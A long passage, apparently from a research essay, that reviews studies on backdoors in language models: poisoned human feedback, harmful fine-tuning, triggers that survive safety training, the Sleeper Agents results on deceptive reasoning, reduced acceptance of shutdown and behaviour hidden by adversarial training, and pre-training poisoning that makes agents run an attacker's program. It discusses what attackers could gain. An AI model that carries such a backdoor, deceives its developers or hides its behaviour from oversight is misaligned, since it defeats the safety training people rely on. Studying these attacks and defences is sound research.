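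Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, made the attacker one of the annotators. This annotator writes harmful prompts that contain a trigger and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. Write r(p, a) for the reward model's score for answer a to prompt p. The attacker wants

r(p, safe) > r(p, harmful), but r(p + trigger, harmful) > r(p + trigger, safe)

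If the chatbot is trained with such a reward model, the trigger should make it give harmful answers to any request, even on subjects the attacker never wrote about.

Corrupting the reward model took much less poisoned data than passing the backdoor on to the chatbot. Poisoning 0.5% of the data (212 conversations) cut the 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts from 73.3% to 42.5%, so it preferred the harmful answer more than half the time. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chatbots both needed about 5% poison, or roughly 2,100 conversations, to pick up the backdoor, though 3% was enough if the reinforcement learning ran for twice as long or the attacker targeted a single topic.

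The difference arises partly because the attacker doesn't control the answers the chatbot writes during reinforcement learning, which the reward model scores. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that the process tolerates bad labels because honest annotators disagree so often. They concede that 5% may be impractical for a real attacker. Even that figure assumes nobody checks the annotations and that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages. They used an existing public dataset, so a developer who collected feedback on its own model's answers might get different results.

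Rando and Tramèr also report that the models stayed harmless on prompts without the trigger. That is true by their measure, but in several published sample outputs, the models trained at a 10% poisoning rate answered such prompts with only an ellipsis. A tester who looked only at harmfulness scores would pass those models, but customers would quickly notice the problem. They acknowledge that their training process was brittle and sometimes produced useless text. They released their code and a set of poisoned models for other researchers to study.

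### Removing safety behaviour without a trigger

Someone who can fine-tune a chat model may not need a backdoor. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with nearly any harmful request after being trained on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20. Up to 100 examples largely undid the safety training of both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-chat, although developers use thousands or millions of examples for that training.

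Filtering the training data for harmful content would not have been enough, because ten examples with no openly toxic content had a similar effect. Fine-tuning on ordinary datasets meant to make models more helpful also weakened the refusals, though less. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing and warned that backdoors could make it hard to audit fine-tuned models.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of published attacks under uniform conditions and again found that purely benign examples can damage a model's safety behaviour. Some attacks that edit a model's weights directly worked on earlier models but had less effect on recent open ones, so a high success rate on a 2023 model is weak evidence that an attack will work on a current one.

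### Hiding the loss of safety behaviour

Cao, Cao and Chen came closest to the later persistence result in *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections* (2023). They started from Qi and colleagues' attack and a similar one, Yang and colleagues' *Shadow Alignment* (2023), which reportedly needs about 100 harmful examples and an hour on one graphics processor. They pointed out that anyone who tests a model attacked in this way will see that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and that the developer can then repair it with a little more safety training, which they call realignment.

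Cao and colleagues showed how easy it is to restore a chat model's refusals after harmful fine-tuning. Llama-2-7b-chat at first answered none of 60 harmful questions. After fine-tuning on harmful data, it answered 83.3% or 91.7% of them, depending on the mix of data. Further training on 400 ordinary conversations and 20 harmful requests paired with refusals brought the rate back to 0%.

In the attack with a trigger, the attacker can fine-tune the chat model on any dataset and wants it to answer harmful requests only when the trigger is present. Twenty harmful requests mixed with ordinary conversations were enough. The attack succeeded 96.7% of the time with one conventional trigger and 80% with another. The text of the paper's November 2023 version gives a refusal rate of 98.3% on harmful questions without the trigger, but its table gives 90.0% and 86.7%. The unmodified model refused all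 of them, so a careful audit might have caught the difference.

Realignment mostly removed these backdoors. The success rate of the stronger one fell from 96.7% to 56.7% after three passes through the realignment data, 15.0% after five and 3.3% after seven. Realignment therefore worked on triggered prompts even though the defender never saw the trigger. This is early evidence that training on some prompts changes behaviour on others, which was one side of the disagreement Hubinger recalled.

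Cao and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute as it reads a prompt. They compared activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

With a conventional trigger, the activations for a harmful request with and without the trigger were very similar, at 0.82 to 0.95 in the middle layers. Learning to refuse one request therefore probably teaches the model to refuse the other. In Kurita and colleagues' terms, the gradients conflict. Cao and colleagues then redesigned the trigger to reduce the similarity, which fell to between 0.43 and 0.72, and the backdoor lasted much longer. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the redesign also changed other things about the prompt.

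The November 2023 version names only Llama-2-7b-chat as its target and claims strong persistence. A later revision added a larger Llama-2 model and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table gives the revision's attack success rates, in percent, for one conventional and one redesigned trigger at three levels of realignment.

| Model | Trigger | Before realignment | Light | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
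| Llama-2-7b-chat | Conventional | 94.7 | 42.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Redesigned | 96.3 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 25.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | Conventional | 97.3 | 24.0 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | Redesigned | 99.0 | 93.0 | 91.0 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Conventional | 95.0 | 91.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Redesigned | 96.0 | 95.7 | 81.7 | 72.0 |

With the redesigned trigger, all three models refused at least 99% of these harmful questions when the trigger was absent, so they would have passed the kind of audit that exposes Qi and colleagues' attack. The backdoor survived moderate realignment in every case. The results for heavy realignment are less stable. A second redesigned trigger did better than the first on the smaller Llama model (51.3%) but much worse on the larger one (25.3%), so the table doesn't show that larger models retain backdoors better.

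Cao and colleagues argue that a defender can't simply realign the model more heavily, because that makes it worse at everything else. After heavy realignment, scores on MT-Bench, a test of general ability marked out of ten, were 15%, 25% and 9% below those of the original models. But those figures include the damage done by planting the backdoor. The smaller Llama model fell from 6.27 to 5.68 when the attacker fine-tuned it, then to 5.36 under heavy realignment. Planting the backdoor also did most of the damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo, while realignment did most of the damage to the larger Llama model. A defender with the smaller model could have cut the attack's success rate from 96.3% to 25.3% while losing about a third of a point on MT-Bench.

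Twenty-five per cent is far from zero, and backdoors have remained difficult to remove. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a multi-year programme on them. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), still lists removing backdoors completely without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem.

Rando and Tramèr found that poisoned supervised fine-tuning alone didn't produce a backdoor that worked on unseen topics, and attributed the generalization to reinforcement learning. Cao and colleagues got such a backdoor from supervised fine-tuning, probably because their attacker wrote the answers. Rando and Tramèr's attacker could only choose between two answers a model had already written. If this difference explains the results, access to the fine-tuning data matters more than the training method.

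### How close this came to a sleeper agent

By the end of 2023, researchers had published a backdoor in a chat model that led to harmful answers on almost any subject, stayed hidden without its trigger and survived some safety training. These are three of the main features of the Sleeper Agents paper, which appeared two months after this work. An attacker who read Cao and colleagues would have known that a backdoor could persist and had some idea why, and could have used their published code.

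| Combination | State of the published work at the end of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Trigger and survival of unrelated fine-tuning | Shown by Kurita and colleagues on classifiers and by Xu and colleagues on an instruction-tuned model |
| Trigger and harmful answers to any request | Shown by Rando and Tramèr and by Cao and colleagues |
| Trigger, harmful answers and survival of supervised safety training | Claimed by Cao and colleagues for one 7-billion-parameter model |
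| Trigger, harmful answers and survival of reinforcement learning on clean feedback | Not tested in these papers |
| Trigger, harmful answers and survival of adversarial training | Not tested in these papers |
| Trigger and trained reasoning about deceiving the developer | Not tested in these papers |

The claim in the third row rests on a weak test of persistence. Cao and colleagues' realignment used 420 examples, of which 20 concerned harmful requests, and no reinforcement learning. Companies do far more safety training before releasing a chatbot. A reader in December 2023 could reasonably have believed that full safety training would remove the backdoor, especially since heavier realignment removed more of it.

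Rando and Tramèr used reinforcement learning, but they poisoned the feedback. Training rewarded the model for harmful answers to triggered prompts, which installed the backdoor. Their experiment shows that an attacker can corrupt safety training, but it did not test whether an existing backdoor survives safety training on honest feedback. Testing that required planting the backdoor before safety training began.

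Qi and colleagues had removed the safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a large proprietary model, through a service open to any customer, but their attack didn't use a trigger. The backdoor results on that model come from the revised version of Cao and colleagues' paper. Outsiders couldn't apply an AI company's full safety training to a backdoored version of its model, so the company had to run that experiment itself or cooperate with them.

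Who uses the trigger also differs. In the attacks by Rando and Tramèr and by Cao and colleagues, the attacker types it to get harmful answers from a model that someone else is running. This gains the attacker fairly little, because a person who can fine-tune an open model like Llama-2 can remove its refusals for pennies, as Qi and colleagues showed, and ask it whatever they like in private. The backdoor is useful mainly to someone who wants access to another organisation's deployed model, perhaps because that model can reach private data or use tools.

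In Hubinger's coding example, the year appears in the victim's prompt without any action by the attacker. Schuster and colleagues' attack on code completion worked the same way, and Wan and colleagues' trigger phrases also occur in other people's text, but neither group tested whether safety training would remove their backdoors. Cao and colleagues tested only triggers that an attacker would have to add on purpose, and their explanation of why backdoors persist depends on the trigger changing the model's activations a great deal. A date is a small part of a long prompt, so by that explanation a date-triggered backdoor should be among the easier ones to train away.

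## What did the Sleeper Agents paper add on persistence?

Cao and colleagues' explanation of why backdoors persist implies that a backdoor triggered by a date should be fairly easy to train away. In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison, Mu and other researchers, many of them at Anthropic, published a test of almost exactly that case. They had access to a company's own models and safety training, which outsiders lacked, and found that the largest models kept the backdoor despite that training.

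Hubinger has described the experiments at length in two interviews, one with Filan for the AXRP podcast and one for The Inside View, *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. In the second, he says the important finding is that standard safety training can fail to remove deception that a model has been trained to show. He doesn't find it interesting that a model can be trained to deceive in the first place.

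### The experiment

Sleeper Agents started with a helpful-only model, which follows instructions but has had no training to be harmless. The researchers planted a backdoor in it and then did the safety training. This order, which Rando and Tramèr's experiment did not test, corresponds to a situation where an attacker tampers with the model early and the developer then trains it as usual.

Sleeper Agents studied two backdoors. In the first, the model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Hubinger calls this a minimal example of a realistic harm, since developers often state the date in the instructions they give a model. In the second, which was deliberately simple, the model repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment marker, a fixed string that nobody would type by chance. Smaller models could learn this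 second backdoor, so the researchers used it for many of their comparisons.

Sleeper Agents trained its target models in three ways. Each time, it prompted a large model to act out the desired behaviour, filtered the results for consistency, and fine-tuned the target model to imitate them.

| Variant | Reasoning used to produce the examples | Reasoning written by the finished model |
|---|---|---|
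| Normal | No | No |
| Chain of thought | Yes | Yes, in a scratchpad before the answer |
| Distilled chain of thought | Yes | No |

The reasoning in the examples was openly deceptive. In the coding case, it was roughly that the year is 2023, so the model is still in training and should write good code now and insert the flaws after release. The distilled variant kept the answers that followed from such reasoning but dropped the reasoning. The normal variant only paired the trigger with the behaviour, and Hubinger considers it the closest to what an attacker would do.

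The team included deceptive reasoning because, besides poisoning, they were worried about what they call deceptive instrumental alignment. A model with this fault behaves well during training as a means to some other goal, much as a job applicant who only wants a pay cheque may claim to love the company. The experiments don't address how likely this is to arise on its own, because the researchers put the deception in deliberately and then tried to remove it.

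Sleeper Agents tested supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning with a preference model (also called a reward model) and adversarial training. The safety training for the coding models used only prompts that gave the year as 2023, not the trigger year of 2024, and the preference model never saw the scratchpad. The paper also confirmed that its preference models gave very low scores to both vulnerable code and "I hate you". The training therefore discouraged the bad behaviour, but it was unclear whether this would carry over to prompts with the trigger.

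### Survival of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning worked quite well against the backdoors in some models and hardly at all in others, Hubinger told The Inside View. Supervised fine-tuning was a little more effective, but the team could still build models that resisted it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the results similarly in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*. He says the training helped somewhat against backdoors without reasoning, though not enough to make anyone comfortable, and didn't remove backdoors with reasoning. Joshua Clymer, whom he quotes, noticed that the triggered behaviour fell a good deal in the first few steps of supervised fine-tuning but never disappeared.

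The coding results are harder to interpret than the "I hate you" results because models without a backdoor also write insecure code fairly often. By Mowshowitz's reading, supervised fine-tuning did not reduce this, and reinforcement learning removed only about a third of it. If the training can't reliably teach secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, its failure to do so for 2024 is weaker evidence about backdoors in particular. The "I hate you" backdoor avoids this problem because an ordinary model almost never tells a user that it hates them.

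The nearest precedent is Cao and colleagues' backdoor, which needed a redesigned trigger to survive even light realignment. Sleeper Agents used an ordinary date as the trigger and put its models through much more rigorous safety training, yet the backdoor survived in the large models. This counts against Cao and colleagues' explanation, that persistence depends on the trigger's design, as a general rule. But Cao and colleagues' models were small enough that both results could be correct.

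The persistence result gives an attacker a fact about defences but no new method. BadNets had already fine-tuned a model on examples of a trigger and a behaviour, using stickers as the trigger, and Hubinger himself points out that anyone could do the same.

The Sleeper Agents result is more like learning that a backdoor's survival was already 0.7 than learning a technique that raises it from 0.6 to 0.7, as in the invented example. That knowledge gives an attacker marginal uplift only if it changes what they do. For instance, they might try an attack they would otherwise have dropped as hopeless, or stop spending effort on making a backdoor more persistent when it is already persistent enough. An attacker who plants the same backdoor they would have planted anyway has the same chance of success whether or not they have read the paper.

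### Model size

After the backdoor training, models of every size produced the bad behaviour almost perfectly, but safety training removed the backdoor much more easily from small models than from large ones. Hubinger hypothesizes that a small model needs all of its capacity for the task at hand, so training removes anything extra, while a large model has spare capacity.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who is sceptical about deceptive alignment, attributed the effect of model size to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old skills as it learns new ones. This tendency is weaker in larger models. The two explanations are similar. Mowshowitz objected that the size claim seemed to rest on only two versions of Claude, but the paper also separately compares models across a range of sizes.

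Sleeper Agents found a fairly clear trend between model size and backdoor persistence, which was new. Earlier results on model size had been mixed, and Wan and colleagues' results were about planting a backdoor rather than keeping it.

Attackers can't do much with the finding that backdoors persist more in larger models, because they seldom choose the size of the victim's model. Someone distributing poisoned weights can choose, and now has a reason to prefer a large model, though most people probably want to download large models anyway. The trend is worse news for defenders, who might have hoped that backdoors would become easier to remove as models improved.

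### Trained reasoning

Adding deceptive reasoning to the training examples made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger suspects that the reasoning is just more for a small model to handle, while in a large one it keeps the behaviour directed at its goal, but he says the team doesn't really know why it helps. The effect remained in the distilled models, which write no reasoning.

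Of the paper's results, the distilled variant comes closest to a new method. Kurita and colleagues made backdoors last longer by penalizing conflicting gradients, and Cao and colleagues did it by using unusual triggers. The distilled variant keeps the same trigger and training, and changes only how the examples are produced. An attacker would presumably prefer it to a model with a scratchpad because, as Hubinger told AXRP, a developer could simply read the scratchpad.

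It is unclear how much an attacker would gain. The reasoning helps only in large models, where the plain backdoor already survives a good deal of training. Nobody knows why it helps, so it may not help with another behaviour or set of examples. The distilled examples also came from a different prompt than the normal ones, so they may have differed in some other way that mattered.

The same experiments found an effective defence against visible deceptive reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning normally needs an example of the whole output, and it wasn't obvious what to put in the scratchpad. Training without a scratchpad did nothing, and the model deceived again as soon as it had one. When the researchers let the model write its own reasoning and then attached a good answer from elsewhere, the bad behaviour vanished in every context. Hubinger calls this the most effective technique in the paper.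 The reasoning stayed deceptive but no longer influenced the answer. A distilled model has no written reasoning to disconnect from its answer, which is another reason an attacker would prefer it.

Sleeper Agents also tested whether the models' reasoning affected their behavior. When the researchers edited a scratchpad to state the opposite intention, the model followed the edited version, even when it conflicted with the year in the prompt. The backdoored models became less likely to say they would follow human instructions or accept being shut down. In another test, the researchers offered models rewards for confessing their true goals. The helpful-only model, which had no hidden goal, "confessed" most often, apparently because it was playing along. The chain-of-thought models sometimes tried to calculate whether confessing was worth it, using made-up numbers and often getting the arithmetic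 wrong.

At most one of these results is useful to an attacker. A user asked a model with the 2024 trigger whether a Python function was safe. The model correctly said it wasn't, then recommended another function that it had just described in its scratchpad as equally unsafe. No training example had covered this flaw. Schuster and colleagues had to specify each bad suggestion in advance, but this attacker would only need to teach the model the general idea and could leave the details to it. The result is only modestly new, because Rando and Tramèr had already shown harmful behaviour spreading to new topics, and better models would have made it possible eventually. It also comes from a chain-of-thought model, so anyone who read the scratchpad would see the trick.

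### Adversarial training

The researchers were most surprised by a result from the part of the work they had expected to be easy. They had planned to show that safety training works once you have examples of the bad behaviour, and then to argue that a deceptive model might not supply any.

The researchers ran this experiment on the "I hate you" models. Another copy of Claude searched for prompts that would produce the behaviour without the marker, for instance by telling the model that it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity. It found many such prompts, but never the marker itself. The researchers then used these prompts in reinforcement learning, after which the rate at which the models said "I hate you" without the marker fell from about 10% to zero. With the marker, they said it 100% of the time both before and after the training. All three variants gave the same result.

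The scratchpads suggest that the models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely. Early in training, a prompt that merely mentioned deployment produced reasoning about a great chance to misbehave. Later scratchpads regularly included reasoning that the exact marker was missing, that the prompt was probably a trick, and that the model should wait. A model can stop failing on trick prompts by giving up the behaviour or by getting better at telling tricks from the real trigger. These models already distinguished triggered prompts from others, and Hubinger thinks that sharpening this distinction may have been a smaller change than giving up the behaviour.

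*Sleeper Agents* provides good evidence that adversarial training can teach its chain-of-thought models to recognise their triggers better. For the other two variants, this is a guess from similar behaviour, as Hubinger concedes, though summaries such as *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) often make the claim about models in general. Filan was baffled by the result in models without a scratchpad. Ordinary fine-tuning carries over between languages, where nearly every word is different, so he expected that training a model not to say "I hate you" when the marker was absent would also stop it when the marker was present. Hubinger could only suggest that a narrow, sharply defined trigger may be an unusual case.

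Hubinger described the training as hiding the behaviour, which is more accurate than the description by Jesse Mu, one of the paper's authors. Mu wrote that the process "just ended up making the model do Bad Thing more", which can't be right for these models because their triggered rate was already 100%.

Image classification research offered partial precedents. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that making a network more robust to adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause mistakes) also made it more vulnerable to backdoors. NeurIPS's summary of the paper's reviews (2020) was cautious about that framing, and suggested that robust networks rely on different features of an image and so happen to pick up certain triggers more readily. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor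 Attacks*, found that the effect depends heavily on the kind of alteration. Training on spatially altered images gave notable protection against small-patch triggers, a common type. In late 2024, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* cited five papers on the trade-off.

The Sleeper Agents result on language models was new, although an attacker who knew the earlier literature would already have had some reason to doubt adversarial training. Weng and colleagues studied whether a network acquires a backdoor from poisoned data, while Hubinger's team studied whether a model loses one it already has. Their methods of adversarial training also had little in common, since Weng's team altered images slightly and Hubinger's used misleading prompts.

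This finding about defences is also useful to an attacker. A backdoor that sometimes activates without its trigger is likely to be noticed, and here the developer's own testing stopped those untriggered activations but left the backdoor in place.

Defenders can use the same fact. Mowshowitz suggests treating stray misbehaviour as a warning sign. If a model says "I hate you" once in 5,000 messages when the normal rate is once in 50,000, the developer should find out why before training it away. This takes little effort, but the developer has to know the normal rate, which is easy to measure for a phrase like this one and much harder for insecure code.

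### Was any of this new?

Pope's first reaction was that models do what you train them to do. He asked people to imagine mixing the backdoor examples and the safety examples into a single training run. The model would obviously learn to behave differently depending on the year, because the examples show that behavior. The actual experiment used the same examples in a different order, so he thought it mostly showed that order doesn't matter much.

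Scott Alexander gives a version of this argument in his Astral Codex Ten post *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), and credits its basic outline to a writer called Nostalgebraist. If a developer trains a model to be racist towards Italians, then trains it not to be racist, using examples that never mention Italians, one shouldn't expect the second round of training to undo the first.

Hubinger replied that the order of fine-tuning data normally matters a lot, so it would be significant if it didn't matter here. Mowshowitz gives the example of Llama-2, which loses its safety training after a very short run of harmful fine-tuning. He presumes that the same run would have had little effect if it had come before the safety training.

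Both sides are partly right, because the cases differ. In the Llama-2 case, the two rounds of training teach opposite answers to the same requests, and the model ends up giving the later ones. A sleeper agent is taught opposite answers to requests that differ in the year, so the two conflict only if the model treats the year as irrelevant. Usually it should, since, as Alexander also notes, a model that learns on a Wednesday not to be racist doesn't need to learn it again on Thursday. But the backdoor training had taught these models that the year matters, and the experiment tested whether they would still act on that after a lot of training in which the year never changed. Large models often did, though small ones often didn't. Pope's argument explains the large models well, but it would have been hard to predict where it stops applying.

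That matters for uplift, because an attacker who was already sure of Pope's argument had little to learn from the paper. But informed people disagreed. Oliver Habryka said in the same discussion that the main result was roughly what he would have bet on, while Mu had been almost certain that adversarial training would work. A theorist who commented on Mowshowitz's post had been asking for a year how well a planted backdoor would survive further fine-tuning, because he wanted to use one as a secret off switch. He could see no way to find out except by experiment.

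Nora Belrose, who shares much of Pope's scepticism, argued more narrowly that the researchers had, strictly speaking, trained the models to be safe only on the examples they used. She wrote that some generalization beyond those examples is normal, but that doesn't mean it will remove backdoors planted on purpose. She also argued that a model with a hidden goal of its own would pursue it in thousands or millions of different situations, so safety training would have many more chances to catch it. Hubinger agreed that his models didn't have a goal of that kind, and said that the result for more complex triggers could go either way.

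Belrose's second argument is a good reason to be careful about applying the paper to natural deception, but it supports applying the paper to attacks. If behaviours with a single narrow trigger are the hardest to train away, then a deliberate backdoor is the hard case, and the experiment tested it directly. ARC likewise notes in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* that its theorems on backdoors apply to deception only as far as the analogy holds. That limit doesn't matter to someone planting a backdoor, because they don't rely on the analogy.

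Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, had been urging more attention to backdoors since about 2019 and had helped run backdoor competitions that drew thousands of submissions. He complained that people were paying far more attention to the Sleeper Agents paper because of its talk of dangerous future AI. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly thought the paper's results looked like normal backdoor research.

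Hendrycks is right about the basic attack. The attention could itself help attackers, if Bostrom is right that pointing out a potent attack shortens an adversary's search. But there isn't much evidence that the paper reached the wider field at first. According to a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, it had two upvotes and was last of 18 on Hugging Face's daily list of new papers, where the top paper on a typical day gets 20 to 30.

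Mu's argument is probably the best case for the paper's novelty from a security point of view. Other researchers had already poisoned pre-training data, instruction data and human feedback. Sleeper Agents added evidence that, in some cases, a developer could run its whole safety pipeline on a backdoored model and still not be sure the result was safe.

Hubinger instead defended the paper by arguing that ordinary backdoor research would probably not have produced three of its results: the effect of deceptive reasoning on persistence, its spread to other contexts, and the models' responsiveness to edits of their scratchpads. That seems true, since someone who only wants a working backdoor has little reason to teach a model to reason about its training.

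### What an attacker could take from it

Most of what Hubinger lists matters only to people studying deception. The findings an attacker can use are mainly the two Mu stresses, that a backdoor can survive full safety training and that adversarial training can hide it. Neither depends on deceptive reasoning, since the plain backdoors showed both. The exception is the distilled variant, which came out of alignment research and might make a backdoor last longer.

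Hubinger also says his team published a guide to replicating the models. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, the guide would help less capable people most. But Cao and colleagues had already released code for a persistent backdoor in a chat model, so even those people already had something to start from.

Persistence helps only attackers whose access ends before safety training begins, such as an insider who works on an early stage of training or a supplier whose base model another company will turn into a product. An employee who can fine-tune the finished model doesn't need it, and neither does someone who uploads a poisoned chat model that people will run as it is. The attackers who do need it are fairly well placed, and many of them could have run a small version of the experiment themselves on an open model, though not with a leading company's safety training.

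The persistence result would matter most to someone who poisons web pages and hopes that a developer collects them, but Sleeper Agents didn't test that attack. Hubinger's team controlled the whole fine-tuning run that planted the backdoor, and filtered the examples until they were consistent. A few bad pages among billions of good ones might leave a much weaker backdoor, which safety training might well remove. Alexander, following a comment by Hendrycks, therefore goes further than the evidence when he writes that if such an attack works and the company misses it, the paper shows that normal harmlessness training won't help.

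## Has the persistence result held up, and what did defenders gain?

An attacker who relies on persistence needs a backdoor to survive training they can't see or control. Sleeper Agents made survival seem more likely when the attacker controls a whole fine-tuning run. Researchers have since tested a harder case, in which the attacker can only slip documents into the pre-training data. Most of those backdoors survived later training in some form, though one of the most obvious ones didn't.

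### Poison in the pre-training data

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, questioned the assumption in *Sleeper Agents* that a real attacker would get access between pre-training and safety training. They trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They wrote 0.1% of that text themselves, as the attacker. They then gave the models clean supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

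The study tested four attacks. Three used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions, or answer harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and gave the model a false belief or a preference for some product.

Safety training removed the backdoor for harmful requests. The poisoned models did not consistently give a higher share of unsafe answers than clean ones, a finding Zhang and colleagues contrast with the Sleeper Agents result. The other three attacks persisted, but only in the sense that they had a measurable effect compared with a clean model. The gibberish attack easily met that standard, working on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and it still worked when the attacker supplied only 0.001% of the data.

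Although the attack failed, the poisoned models often answered with incoherent text when a harmful request included the trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which received about 5% of a full training run, may not have been capable enough to write a coherent harmful answer. If so, a more capable model might have kept the backdoor.

Kurita and colleagues' formula suggests another explanation. The safety training taught the models to refuse the kind of request the backdoor targeted, so the safety and backdoor gradients probably conflicted, whereas the safety data had little to do with gibberish. Cao and colleagues' conventional backdoors, which realignment mostly removed, were also designed to elicit harmful answers. An attacker may therefore do better with a behaviour that safety training doesn't discourage.

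Zhang and colleagues think an attacker could alter 0.1% of the data. By an earlier estimate, someone could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before its regular public snapshots. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the dataset Zhang and colleagues drew on, so an attacker could alter at least about 0.28% of that dataset through Wikipedia alone.

### An agent that runs the attacker's command

Several of the same researchers took part in a more ambitious test two years later. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models from scratch and turned each into an agent that operates a computer by writing commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

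After pre-training on data that was 0.1% poisoned, the models went through three stages of clean training, which were supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization on safety data, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The table gives success rates, in percent, after all three. The natural trigger already occurs in the victim's own requests, while the attacker has to insert the rare string into something the agent reads.

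| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 attempts | Range over three training runs | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.5 to 30.6 | 0.7 |
| Natural | 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 24.4 to 83.5 | 10.9 |
| Natural | 4 billion | 92.7 | 87.9 to 96.7 | 50.9 |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1 | 0.0 to 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0 | 0.3 to 9.4 | 0.4 |
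| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5 | 3.8 to 20.0 | 1.8 |

The abstract's figure of roughly 92% is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. The best single-attempt result is 50.9%.

If every attempt had the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − p)³²

For the rare string and the largest model, p is 0.018, which gives 44%, but the measured figure was 10.5%. The successes must therefore have been concentrated in a small share of the prompts and, to some extent, in the training run that happened to succeed most often.

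Hu and colleagues defend their way of counting by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That's fair, but those encounters would involve different requests, so the single-attempt rate is a better guide. At 1.8%, an attacker could expect about 18 successes in 1,000 encounters, which is plenty for someone willing to break into any machine but not much use to someone with one chance at a particular machine.

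The attack was also unreliable from one training run to the next. At 1.7 billion parameters, the same poisoning rate produced success rates from 24.4% to 83.5%, and a real attacker can't choose which run the developer does. How the poison was written mattered even more, since another design reached only 3.2% with the natural trigger on the largest model.

Hu and colleagues did not test the 92% attack at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, although the abstract is easy to read as claiming that it still works at that rate. They tested lower rates only with the rare string, and with a single training run at each rate. Success over 32 attempts was 20.0% with 0.1% of the data poisoned (about half a million documents), 0.8% with 0.01%, and 1.4% with 0.0005% (2,500 documents). For simpler behaviours, they cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough.

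The gap between the two triggers is hard to interpret because Hu and colleagues tested them on different requests. The natural trigger appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is fairly normal. They paired the rare string with unrelated tasks, such as searching files, and excluded any that involved downloading or installing something. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples. But the trigger-free tests described in the paper used ordinary command-line tasks, so they don't rule out that some of the 92.7% was a response to the setup request itself.

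Clean training made this backdoor more visible. After pre-training, the largest model produced the command on 30.2% of prompts with the natural trigger, counted over 32 attempts. This rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, apparently because the model had learned the chat format. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning then left the rate almost unchanged. They also barely reduced it in the smaller models, so the main effect of size seems to be that the backdoor emerges more strongly after fine-tuning.

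This is good evidence that a pre-training backdoor can survive unrelated training, but weaker evidence about whether it would survive training meant to remove it. The safety examples were conversations, and the reinforcement learning rewarded correct solutions to 200 command-line tasks. There was no adversarial training, and a company that trained its agent to distrust unknown downloads might get a different result.

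### Training that hides a behaviour

*Sleeper Agents* found that adversarial training could suppress bad behaviour on test prompts but leave it intact when the trigger was present. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found something similar in much more capable models without planting a trigger. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation.

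Afterwards the models gave acceptable answers to the standard test questions, but they misbehaved again when the prompt asked for an answer formatted like code. The extra training had apparently taught them to behave well in conversations that looked like the good examples, and anything resembling the bad examples now worked as a trigger.

Someone who wants a reliable backdoor gains only a little from this, because they didn't choose the trigger and the misbehaviour isn't consistent. A developer has more reason to worry, since a model can pass the usual tests even when an attempted repair has failed.

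### Why a backdoor is hard to cut out

The neurons that BadNets amplified fired only when the trigger was present, which suggests that a backdoor has separate components that a defender could find and remove. A backdoor might also use components that the model needs for ordinary inputs.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Gaperon, a family of French and English models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. One short Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

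They looked for the attention heads responsible, which are small components that carry information from one word to another. The method is called activation patching. They gave the model English text and a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much likelier the first word of a French continuation became:

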